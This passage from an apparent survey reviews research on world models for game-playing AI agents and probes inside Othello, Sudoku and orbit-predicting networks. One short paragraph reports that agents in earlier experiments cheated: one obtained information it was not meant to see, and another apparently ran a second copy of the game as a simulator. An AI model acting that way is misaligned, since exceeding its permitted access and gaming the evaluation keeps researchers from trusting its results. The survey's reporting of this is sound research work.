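Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much a code world model adds when the language model is already a capable programmer. He compared four versions of one agent on the 25 public games:

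- The text version keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The program version also has to maintain a simulator and planning code.
- The simplified version also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The replay-checked version also gets templates and tools that rerun every recorded attempt in the simulator. Its instructions require each predicted screen to match the real one exactly, cell by cell.

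All four versions could write and run Python, so the text version could use short scripts. The study tests whether maintaining a simulator helps, and does not compare agents that can use code with agents that cannot.

| Language model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Replay-checked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
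| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | – | – | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | – | – | 98.8 |

The choice of language model often affected the score more than the version of the agent. At extra-high effort, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the text version's score by 32 points, while the best and worst versions of the GPT-5.5 agent differed by five points. Requiring a program but not replay checks lowered the score in three of the four main settings, perhaps because maintaining the simulator took effort away from solving the game.

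The replay-checked version came first every time, though sometimes by less than a point. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much compute as the text version, by Rodionov's measure of the text each model processed. Rodionov added the templates and tools together with the replay checks, so they may account for part of the advantage.

He later tested GPT-5.6 Sol with an updated harness. It completed all 183 levels at maximum effort with text alone, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The replay-checked version used even fewer actions but more than three times the computing resources.

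Each version played each game only once per setting, and a single run could go badly wrong. The replay-checked GPT-5.5 agent scored 4.8 on one game at extra-high effort and 85.9 on the same game at high effort. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so their training data may have included those games.

Rodionov also had to guard against cheating. In his earlier experiments, one agent obtained information he had not meant it to see, and another apparently ran a second copy of the game as a simulator. He blocked web access and second copies of the game for this study.

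### When to build or repair the program

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati make the program optional in their system, Tycho, and test who should write it and when. A Tycho program must have four functions, which set up a level's starting state from the first screen, update the state after an action, draw the predicted screen, and decide whether the level has been won or lost. The state can include facts that the screen does not show, such as a move limit. The program can leave uncertain cells blank instead of guessing.

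Running a program can expose a wrong rule. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol's program assumed that every piston extends downwards. A search through all 6,888 states reachable in the program found no way to finish the level. The model's next hypothesis was that a piston extends away from the surface that supports it. The first move of its new plan confirmed the direction, and the twelfth confirmed that a piston could carry a piece through a barrier. The model finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

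Lehmann and colleagues compared four arrangements, all using Claude Opus 4.8, on the public games. The accuracy column gives the share of screen changes that the program predicted correctly before the agent moved.

| Arrangement | Score | Levels completed | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No program | 79.1 | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| The playing agent writes the program when it chooses | 85.4 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
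| The playing agent asks a separate builder for it | 88.5 | 166 | 16.2% | $6,510 |
| The builder repairs it automatically after errors | 83.1 | 162 | 88.1% | $9,020 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate programs but not the best play. The agent using it had a working program before only 52% of its moves, and the accuracy figure excludes the rest. An accurate program also helps little if the agent has the wrong goal. In one game, the agent that could request a builder learned the mechanics but made 314 moves towards several wrong goals without completing a level.

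The researchers ran each arrangement only once. They also checked how much the differences depended on the choice of games, and only the requested builder's advantage over no program clearly held up.

In November 2026, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison with four newer models and three runs per arrangement. Every arrangement averaged at least 98.7, so they could be distinguished only by number of actions and cost. GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra built and used programs without prompting, and with a builder they needed about 4–6% fewer actions than without a program. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never built one unless the harness did so automatically. With automatic repair, Fable 5.2 used 12–14% fewer actions than in the other arrangements, and Opus 5.5 used about 6% fewer than with no program, at roughly three times the cost.

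The strongest models can finish the public games without leaving a program that a person could check. A developer who wants a readable simulator may therefore have to require one and pay for it.

Reported scores also depend on how researchers select runs. *Schema* (2026) keeps an editable program and tests it against the whole recorded history before using it to plan. Lehmann and colleagues point out that its score of 98.98 on the public games came from using another model to replay the games on which it did badly, then keeping the better attempt at each. Tycho scored 100 with one attempt per game.

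### Rulebooks in plain language

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) describes an agent that learns mainly through two written documents, a rulebook of how the game works and a playbook of strategy. It starts knowing only which actions it can take. After each game, a language model reads the full record and revises both documents, which the agent consults in the next game. The agent learned Minesweeper, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and Frozen Lake (crossing a grid without falling into holes). Repeatedly revising the documents was essential to its continued improvement.

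A Minesweeper rulebook might state that a number shows how many mines are next to a square, without specifying whether diagonal neighbours count. A program must either include them or leave them out, and replaying recorded games can then show whether that choice is right.

Models may also write notes that people find hard to follow. GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One note reads `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18)`, which records where to click for two controls. A reader with the game on screen could decode it, but not immediately.

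The notes may also omit much of what the model has worked out. At high reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. The adapter also condenses long conversations, so the hidden reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, someone who read only the notes from the adapter runs could miss rules the model was using.

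*WARC* (November 2026) instead uses a neural model that learns new mechanics during play and produces no rulebook to read or program to edit.

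## Testing and proving learned rules

A program that reproduces every recorded move may still be wrong about positions outside the record. Such errors matter a great deal for planning, because a search looks for positions that seem good, and a wrong rule can make a losing position seem good.

Researchers often call a program "verified" once it passes such a test, and some do so after a weaker one. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, accept a program if it runs and never breaks the conditions its user declared. When a small language model wrote the programs, they all passed this test, although none followed every branch of the rules correctly.

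### A program that passes the test and loses

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured how much harm a single missing rule can do. He added a rule to the 5×5 chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues invented, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. Under the new rule, if both generals are still on the board after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins.

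The new rule decided only 2.5% of random games, because most of them ended sooner. The study used games between two Monte Carlo tree searches to represent skilled play. These games often lasted much longer, and the rule decided about half of them. A program without the rule can therefore match every transition in a sample of random games. Such a program was also right about at least 98% of the positions that its own search visited.

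To measure how omitting the extra rule affected play, Aguilar Martín had two copies of the same search play each other under the real rules. When both copies planned with the correct program, the first won 49.5% of the games, counting a draw as half a win. When the first copy planned without the extra rule, it won 40.4%. Each figure comes from 2,400 games, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.5 to 11.7 percentage points. The program without the rule got too few positions wrong to affect its average accuracy, but those errors lowered the first copy's win rate.

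He wrote that incomplete program by hand, so that the missing rule was its only difference from the correct program. He also had GPT-5.4-mini write 20 programs from instructions that left the rule out. Nine passed the test, all from samples in which the rule never came up. These nine won only 34.5% of their games, possibly because they also contained other errors. None of the programs from the ten samples that included the rule passed. With complete instructions, all 20 programs passed and played almost as well as the correct one.

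The same kind of test worked well on simpler games. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín took a program that had passed the test, compared it with the real game in all 5,478 reachable positions, and found no error that could affect play. He also tried adding rules to connect four, but every rule that mattered much to a skilled player also came up often in random games. The test fails when skilled and random play lead to different positions.

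### How often a test misses a rule

Suppose a rule comes up in a share r of random games, which Aguilar Martín calls its rarity. One random game misses the rule with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. If they do, the developer accepts the faulty program and pays the *play cost*, which is the drop in its win rate. If any game reveals the rule, the developer rejects the program and pays nothing. The expected harm is therefore:

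expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

The play cost in the chess variant was 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091, and r was about 0.025:

- With 20 test games, the chance of a miss is 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60, and the expected harm is about 0.055.
- With 100 test games, the chance of a miss is about 0.08, and the expected harm is about 0.007.

Reducing the chance of a miss below 1% takes 182 games for this rule. For a rule that comes up once in 1,000 games, it takes about 4,600.

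The formula assumes the games are independent. N counts games, not transitions, and rerunning the same games after each repair does not increase it. The formula also treats the play cost as fixed, however rare the rule is. This was reasonable in the chess variant. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of skilled games that reached it stayed between 18% and 28%.

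He also proved an upper limit on the loss in play from using the faulty program. If the search is run twice with the same random numbers, once with the correct program and once with the faulty one, both runs make identical moves until the search queries a position where the programs differ. The loss therefore can't exceed the probability that the search queries such a position at least once in a game.

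The follow-up *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) explains that the formula is exact for one fixed program, whose loss in play does not depend on the test. If a language model writes a new program from each sample, the formula gives only an estimate, because the same games can affect both the program's quality and its chance of passing.

The follow-up also shows the value of testing on new games. Suppose a language model writes a program from 40 games and the developer tests it on the same 40. A rule with a rarity of 0.025 is missing from those games 36% of the time, and the test then can't show whether the program handles it correctly. If the developer tests on 40 new games instead, the rule has to be missing from both sets to escape the test, which happens only 13% of the time.

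### Rules that appear in the data

A language model can also leave a rule out of its program even when the games it is given show the rule being applied, and the formula does not cover this failure. Aguilar Martín gave 200 random games of the chess variant to two versions of GPT-5.4, and another 200 for each round of repairs. All 40 resulting programs lacked the rule. He then discovered that his error messages had omitted the correct values. After fixing this, he generated 12 more programs, which also lacked the rule, although nine were right about almost everything else.

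Such a program usually fails a test, because it gets the recorded examples of the rule wrong. But repeated testing gives it more chances to pass. In another run, each round used 120 new games, and repairs stopped at the first perfect score. Nine of the 40 programs passed without the rule, apparently because the games in one of their rounds happened to contain no examples of it.

Later results suggest that this failure depends on which rule is missing. In the follow-up, Aguilar Martín asked GPT-5 models to write programs for simple physical systems, again with one rule missing from the instructions. In two of the systems, the missing rule was a single limit, such as a wall that stops a cart. When the data included a collision, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts.

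In a third system, an object freezes when it tries to enter a region of a plane, such as a disc. The models never recovered this rule in 156 attempts. In the version with the most varied data, a three-line curve-fitting program that assumed a circular region found the rule from every sample, so the data contained enough information. When the instructions gave the region's shape and location, the language model worked out the remaining number in all 20 attempts. It had trouble discovering what kind of rule to look for and where the rule applied.

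### Testing positions that skilled play reaches

Random games are an inefficient way to test positions that only skilled players reach. Aguilar Martín built a small game called Beacon to show how badly they can fail. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn, the player chooses between two moves. The player's type determines which move is safe, and the other loses at once. Players who survive then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves they have seen. Skilled players always reach this guessing stage, but two random players reach it on average only once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 games.

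Aguilar Martín wrote a program that infers the opponent's type correctly until the final guess, when it gives the opposite answer. A test on 2,000 random games made 8,156 comparisons and found no mistakes, but the program then lost all 1,200 games against a correct one. Two correct programs always draw. When he replaced one of the random games with a skilled one, the test found four mistakes and rejected the program.

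Beacon is artificial, and the skilled game came from a planner that already had the correct rules. A developer without those rules can still let an agent play the real game and compare its predictions with what happens. In the chess variant, testing on skilled games revealed that a rule was missing, but the language model still did not write the rule after those games were added to the data. Skilled games do not cover everything either, as the ring attack on Go programs shows.

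Games with hidden information need a further test, because comparing complete positions cannot detect errors about what each player sees. Aguilar Martín changed tic-tac-toe so that neither player could see the centre square, and did not mention this in the instructions. The resulting program predicted every transition correctly, but its predictions of what a player could see were right only 2% of the time.

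### From tested rules to proofs

A test covers particular cases, but a proof can cover every possible sequence of moves, including sequences that nobody has tried. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, present a system that learns the rules of ARC-AGI-3 games and then proves things about them. It works in three stages:

1. **Explore.** A language model writes each hypothesis about the game as a short Python program, called a concept. The concept specifies when it applies and checks whether a recorded transition agrees with it. After each batch of actions, the system runs every concept on the whole record, and the agent can't act again until it has corrected or withdrawn any that fail.
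2. **Merge.** The agent turns the concepts into a set of object types, such as tiles and buttons, and rules for what happens to them. It then merges rules that share a structure. A merged rule could pass simply by being vaguer, so the system also tests it on deliberately corrupted transitions. The new rules must reject every one that the old rules rejected.
3. **Prove.** The agent translates the model into Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, and Lean's core program checks every step.

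In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player wins a level by filling every slot with a tile of the right colour. The agent first wrote eleven concepts for four kinds of button. It then replaced them all with a single rule that each button rearranges the tiles in its own fixed way (a permutation). This rule rejected all 55 corrupted transitions that the eleven concepts had rejected, and 21 more.

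The single rule also makes some proofs shorter. Rearranging tiles does not change their colours, so the count of yellow tiles stays the same after any number of presses. Pan and colleagues recoloured the only yellow tile in a level that needs one to win. The count then stays at zero, so the level cannot be won. On levels altered this way, the median proof took 28 lines with the merged rule and about 76 with the eleven concepts.

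Merging can also correct a concept that fits the record too narrowly. In another game, bumping into a wall uses energy, but the agent's concepts applied this only to the two levels where it had hit a wall. The merged rule applied it everywhere. After merging, the agent's rules accepted more than 99% of valid transitions on screens it had never seen, up from about 70%.

With Claude Opus 5, the system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 99.9. A typical game needed only 6 object types and 10 rules, few enough for a person to read. Lean replayed the winning moves for every level, although the Lean versions contain only 220 of the 283 rules. The winning runs took 43% as many actions as the human baseline, but including exploration and failed attempts, the system used 24,604 actions to the baseline's 17,135.

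### Valid proofs from wrong rules

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the system could prove that a level was impossible to win within a budget. They used a game in which a block moves through a maze, casts spells and collects fuel. An exhaustive search of the real game showed that winning took at least 19 units on one modified level and 36 on another. They set each budget one unit below that minimum and ran the system three times on each level.

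These proofs can use a function V that gives a number to every state. V must be zero or less at the goal, and no move may lower it by more than the move costs. Any route from the start to the goal then costs at least V(start). If V(start) is 19 and the budget is 18, no route can reach the goal within the budget.

All six runs with the system produced a Lean proof that the level was impossible under the learned rules. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra produced none in 12 runs without the system, but they were not asked for one. The reported minimum costs are a fairer comparison. The system's first answer was right in four of six runs, compared with one of six for Opus 5.5 and none of six for Astra.

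The system's two wrong answers were 20 instead of 19, and 47 instead of 36. Both proofs followed from the learned rules, but the rules were wrong. In one run, the agent had not learned that the block can collect fuel by growing over it. In the other, it assumed that a shot had failed because of limited range, when terrain had blocked the shot. Both levels were impossible at the budgets set, but the first proof also rules out winning with 19 units, which the real game allows.

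The researchers then told the system that it could win more efficiently, without revealing how. It found and corrected the faulty rule in both cases and wrote new proofs. An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment alone would not get this hint.

A learned model can contain errors and still support a correct proof of impossibility, as long as it reproduces every step of every shortest winning route in the real game. Errors that forbid something the real game allows are especially dangerous because they may exclude one of those routes.

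Pan and colleagues checked the six proofs, including the two repaired ones, against every transition the real game allowed within the budget. Five held for the real game, although the researchers had to extend some to cover moves missing from the learned models. The sixth failed, even though its minimum cost of 19 was correct, because its model was wrong about when the block collects fuel.

The researchers also planted errors to see which the proof checks would catch. The checks rejected all of the 12 invalid proofs but caught none of the 18 wrong game rules, because Lean has no access to the real game.

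A proof can still help someone find a wrong rule, because it shows which rules its conclusion depends on. In 63 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 received a model with one planted error and looked for a move that the model predicted wrongly. It succeeded 17 times without a list of the rules used in the proof and 32 times with one. Even when the researchers told it which rule was wrong, it succeeded only 35 times.

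### Stating a rule without testing it

The Algebraic World Model requires its agent to recheck every concept. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) studied an agent that could write such checks but did not have to. The agent used a compressed version of the language model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to play ARC-AGI-3 games.

The researchers had other AI models read 50 plays that had ended on an unfinished level. The agent stated a rule in all 50. It tested the rule before relying on it in 11 plays, partly tested it in 25 and did not test it in 14. These figures depend heavily on the reader. In a second, blind reading of 32 of the plays, the readers found a test in 21, compared with only 8 in the first reading.

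The agent's code provides less subjective evidence. In 100 other plays, it wrote 9,170 different programs. Only 145 of them defined a function to predict the next state, and only six of those compared the predictions with recorded transitions. This count excludes any checks the agent made in other programs.

Some apparent tests cannot distinguish a right rule from a wrong one. In one game, stepping on a certain tile rotates a key, and the goal opens when the key matches a pattern. The agent stepped on the tile, saw a flash and concluded that it had collected the tile. It then went to the goal, which opened. The goal would have opened under either explanation, so this success did not test the agent's theory, but stepping on the tile again would have. In nine of 18 recorded human games, the player rotated the key again before going to the goal. The agent did so in one of its four plays, but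 four plays are too few for a reliable comparison.

Aioanei and colleagues also trained the language model to check its rules more often by fine-tuning it on 736 replies rewritten to include checks. They then ran the original and fine-tuned versions once each on 30 new games. The share of replies that checked a newly written rule against the record rose from 18% to 82%, but the number of completed levels fell from 141 to 55.

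The trained version's typical reply was more than three times as long, and both versions had the same time limit. Every training example contained a check, so the model had no examples of when to skip one. Its behaviour changed in other ways too, so the experiment does not prove that checking caused the decline. In Rodionov's experiments, by contrast, the agents that had to replay the record scored higher.

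## Finding rules and board states inside networks trained on game records

When a network has learned the rules of a game from examples, there is no program to read or test, so researchers have to look for the rules in its activations. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict the next move in a list of Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

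The network is an eight-layer transformer whose vocabulary consists of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. The researchers gave it no information about the grid, the colours of the discs or the flipping of trapped discs. They trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 human tournament games, holding back the rest for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. This was not self-play, since the network was not trained to win and received no rewards.

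The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the tournament version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with a disc on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. It still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading the board

Predicting legal moves is easier if you know where the discs are, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong, but failed on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that the trained network encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

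The colour labels caused the problem. The network predicts moves for both players, and Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Suppose one direction in the activations is positive when a square holds the mover's disc. A positive value then means a black disc on black's turn and a white disc on white's turn, so a weighted sum meant to detect black discs gets opposite signals on alternate turns.

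When Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used a stricter control to test how much of this a probe could get from the move list without accounting for flipped discs. It compared the Othello probes with summaries of the moves, the fullest of which describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The evidence for a world model was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels. The result also appears in more than one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

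### Changing the board

Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used this information. They took 1,000 positions, altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and let the network continue. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions, counting each missed legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Judged against the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the change to the activations and 0.12 with it.

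The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where it reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised moves for these boards, so it must have computed them from the edited squares.

The original edits took many small adjustments. With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues only needed to add one vector to the activations at each layer. This reduced the errors to 0.10 for changing a disc's owner and 0.02 for removing a disc.

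### Rules or a bag of heuristics?

Othello-GPT appears to have learned Othello's capture rule in pieces, whereas a program can apply one general rule in all eight directions from any square. In a 2024 post, "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", Lin and colleagues described neurons that each handle one small pattern. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one early neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

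This is often right, but it is not a rule of Othello, because the move to A4 may have trapped discs along a different line and left those on B4 and C4 unchanged. In that case, the network gets the board right only if other neurons outweigh this one.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron in the network. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from at most four yes-or-no questions about the squares, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical one of these 913 responds when a particular square is empty, the next square along one diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the square after that holds the mover's disc. This pattern makes the empty square a legal move.

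The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced these neurons with their decision trees, but its predictions became much worse when they removed the neurons instead.

A finer test switched off only the neurons for one line through a square. The probability of playing there fell by 5.7 percentage points when that line made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different line did. It fell to less than 1% of its original value in 5.8% of the first group and 1.5% of the second. That gap was wider for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, at 7.7% and 0.8%. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but other parts of the network also support the same moves.

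The network also seems to use shortcuts that bypass the full board. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first had all 64 squares right and which first had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and more often towards the end. Late positions have few empty squares, most of them legal moves, so the network may not need to track every disc. But editing the network's internal board state still changed its late-game predictions as intended, so it appears to use both methods.

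The network trained on random Othello games has an almost complete internal board, which researchers can edit square by square. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025) is therefore wrong about this network when it reports that researchers who look for a coherent Othello board find only fragments. The article also describes today's generative systems as having bags of heuristics instead of world models. In this network, the heuristics are in how it updates the board and finds legal moves.

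It is also unclear how much this matters in Othello itself. The board is small and fixed, so a separate detector for every line through every square would give the same answers as the general rule. Their answers would differ on a larger board, or where a detector was missing.

### Networks trained on two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues used their MetaOthello variants to see what happens when one network has to learn two sets of rules. They trained each network on 20 million games from each of two variants. In one variant, which differs greatly from Othello, players can move next to any of their own pieces, and they remove trapped pieces instead of flipping them.

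The networks used a shared representation of the board for both games. When the researchers edited this representation in one game using probes trained on the other, the edits worked nearly as well as with probes trained on the same game.

A network trained on both ordinary Othello and a version with the same rules but scrambled square names learned one structure for both games. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. A single rotation of the whole set of directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. Applying such a rotation to the network's activations during an ordinary game made it predict the corresponding moves of the scrambled game almost perfectly.

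Many openings are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between them to a small part of the middle layers. Steering that part changed which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening, and a comparable edit elsewhere did not. A person could therefore understand how a network encodes the board and still not know which rules it will apply.

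### When a move breaks the rules

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examines how Othello-GPT responds to three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a disc that would be legal only for the other player. The total probability the network gives to illegal moves stays low for most of the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

The researchers then put illegal moves into games and trained linear probes on the activations that followed. The probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish the three kinds of illegal move, though they were least accurate on occupied squares.

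They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, compares this with legal games at the same stage, and checks for a change around the suspect move. When given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on moves that trap nothing (76%) than on moves onto occupied squares (60%). Using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components, raised the overall figure to about 75%.

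That is too unreliable to flag individual moves, and the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily. The study is also correlational. Illegal moves leave a trace in the activations, but Cao and colleagues did not edit that trace to test whether the network uses it.

### A decision circuit for Sudoku

Researchers have traced a decision much more completely in a network trained on Sudoku, in which the player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on a solver program's records of 2.7 million puzzles. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

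The researchers first looked inside the Sudoku network for a representation of the board like Othello-GPT's, with one entry for each cell, but linear probes for the digit in a cell were at most about 80% accurate. Probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. The rules require this information, because a digit can go in a cell only if it is missing from that cell's row, column and box.

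Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the Sudoku network used its information about which digits were already in a cell's row, column and box. In 300 puzzles, they edited the activations as if the digit the network was about to place were already in all three. The network's top choice changed in 99% of cases.

They then traced how the network handles a *naked single*, a cell where only one digit is still possible:

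1. In the middle layers, attention heads specialise in particular rows, columns or boxes. They lower the scores of digits that are already there and raise those of missing digits. By the last stage of the final layer, the correct digit ranks first among the nine for its cell in 98.8% of cases.
2. In that last stage, 91 neurons each watch one cell. When only one digit is possible, the cell's neuron raises the scores of all nine digits there by nearly the same amount. The correct digit is already ahead, so it wins.

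On 1,000 boards with at least two naked singles, the researchers switched off the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by an average of 59 percentage points, while the score for the other naked single rose slightly. Disabling a head that specialised in one region made illegal digits more likely in that region but not in a comparable one.

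This comes close to a full account of one decision, but it does not explain how the heads select the cells they attend to. It covers only the simplest deduction, in a single network. When there are no naked singles, the solver uses harder deductions and guesswork, which the researchers did not trace.

The Sudoku circuit is also relevant to the argument about heuristics, because its last stage uses local detectors, with one or two neurons for each of the 81 cells, instead of a general rule that applies to any cell. It works because the detectors cover every cell.

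### Testing a network from outside

Behavioural tests can find gaps in what a network has learned without examining its internals. The obvious test, checking whether each predicted move is legal, is weak. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, still makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

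One proposed test checks whether a network is consistent. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. The test was applied to the two original versions of Othello-GPT and to networks trained to give directions in Manhattan, which learned from lists of turns between pairs of intersections. One of these networks trained on shortest routes based on real taxi journeys, and another on random walks through the streets.

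In a second test, the researchers added detours by giving each of the network's moves a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one. The table gives the share of state pairs that passed the first test and the share of routes or games that stayed valid in the second. The Othello probe figures are the best that Li and colleagues obtained with non-linear probes.

| Training data | State read correctly by a probe | Same continuations from the same state | Valid with 1% detours |
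|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 69% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| Othello, tournament games | 91% | 0% | 66% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 98% | 99% |

Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions 99% of the time, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The detour test closed no streets, so it was milder than press accounts, including Quanta Magazine's, which describe it as blocking 1% of them. Training routes averaged about 40 steps, so only about a third of journeys would have included a detour. The share of valid routes fell by almost as much, which suggests that the network rarely recovered from even one detour.

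Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. For comparison, they added the same number of random mistakes to correct directions, and the map drawn from those was much closer to the real one. Occasional mistakes in following a correct map therefore could not fully explain the network's errors.

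Training data made a large difference in both settings. The tournament version of Othello-GPT had learned to imitate good moves as well as legal ones, but this does not explain its score of zero, because the best move, like the legality of a move, depends on the board and not on how the players reached it. Random games and random walks visit states that skilled players and sensible drivers avoid, and they reach the same state by many more routes.

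### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict its training data almost perfectly without learning the underlying law in a form it can use elsewhere. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

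The simulations used Newton's law, under which the force between a star and a planet depends on their masses and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. They then used a program that searches for simple formulas to summarise the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

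That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network that sees only positions has little evidence of it. But this does not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could work out from the positions. Predicting an orbit also does not require a notion of force, since Kepler accurately described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The experiment is therefore evidence that the network did not organise its knowledge around Newton's law, but not that it knew little about orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, investigated why and argues that a transformer's inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make it favour some patterns over others, guide which world model it learns.

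The same researchers also retrained Othello networks on new tasks. For one task, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a small number of examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move lists that led to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, which was no better than the 0.708 of an untrained one. Othello training did improve the scores of other types of network.

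This is compatible with Othello-GPT's 98% consistency score, because that test stayed within the game the network was trained on. A network can reliably use the board to predict legal moves without using it as the basis for learning something else.

### How a correct board and incoherent rules can coexist

A probe can decode the board perfectly from a network that still fails a consistency test. Suppose two games of tic-tac-toe reach the same position, but crosses played the top-left and bottom-right squares in opposite orders. A probe can decode all nine squares correctly from the activations in both games. But the activations may also record the order of the moves, and later layers could use that information to allow a move after one game and reject it after the other. The probe would not detect this because it is trained to predict only the contents of the nine squares.

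The Manhattan networks show the same pattern at a larger scale. Their activations usually reveal the current intersection, but the turns they allow there also depend on the route taken to reach it. Rules of thumb tied to familiar routes are enough to predict ordinary journeys, but a detour can produce combinations of intersection and earlier route that those rules do not cover.

A network can also make the opposite error, producing correct moves from an incomplete representation of the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong, yet the resulting board had exactly the right legal moves. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task they had trained on, much as MuZero's hidden state only has to contain the information its later predictions require.

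Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between tracking the state of the world and grasping the principles that unify many facts about it. They argue that language models can do both while relying on shallow heuristics for other parts of the same task. On that view, asking whether a network has a world model is too coarse. A researcher has to ask which mechanism produces a given answer, and test it on histories that are rare in the training data.

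## Human concepts in AlphaZero and teaching its knowledge to people

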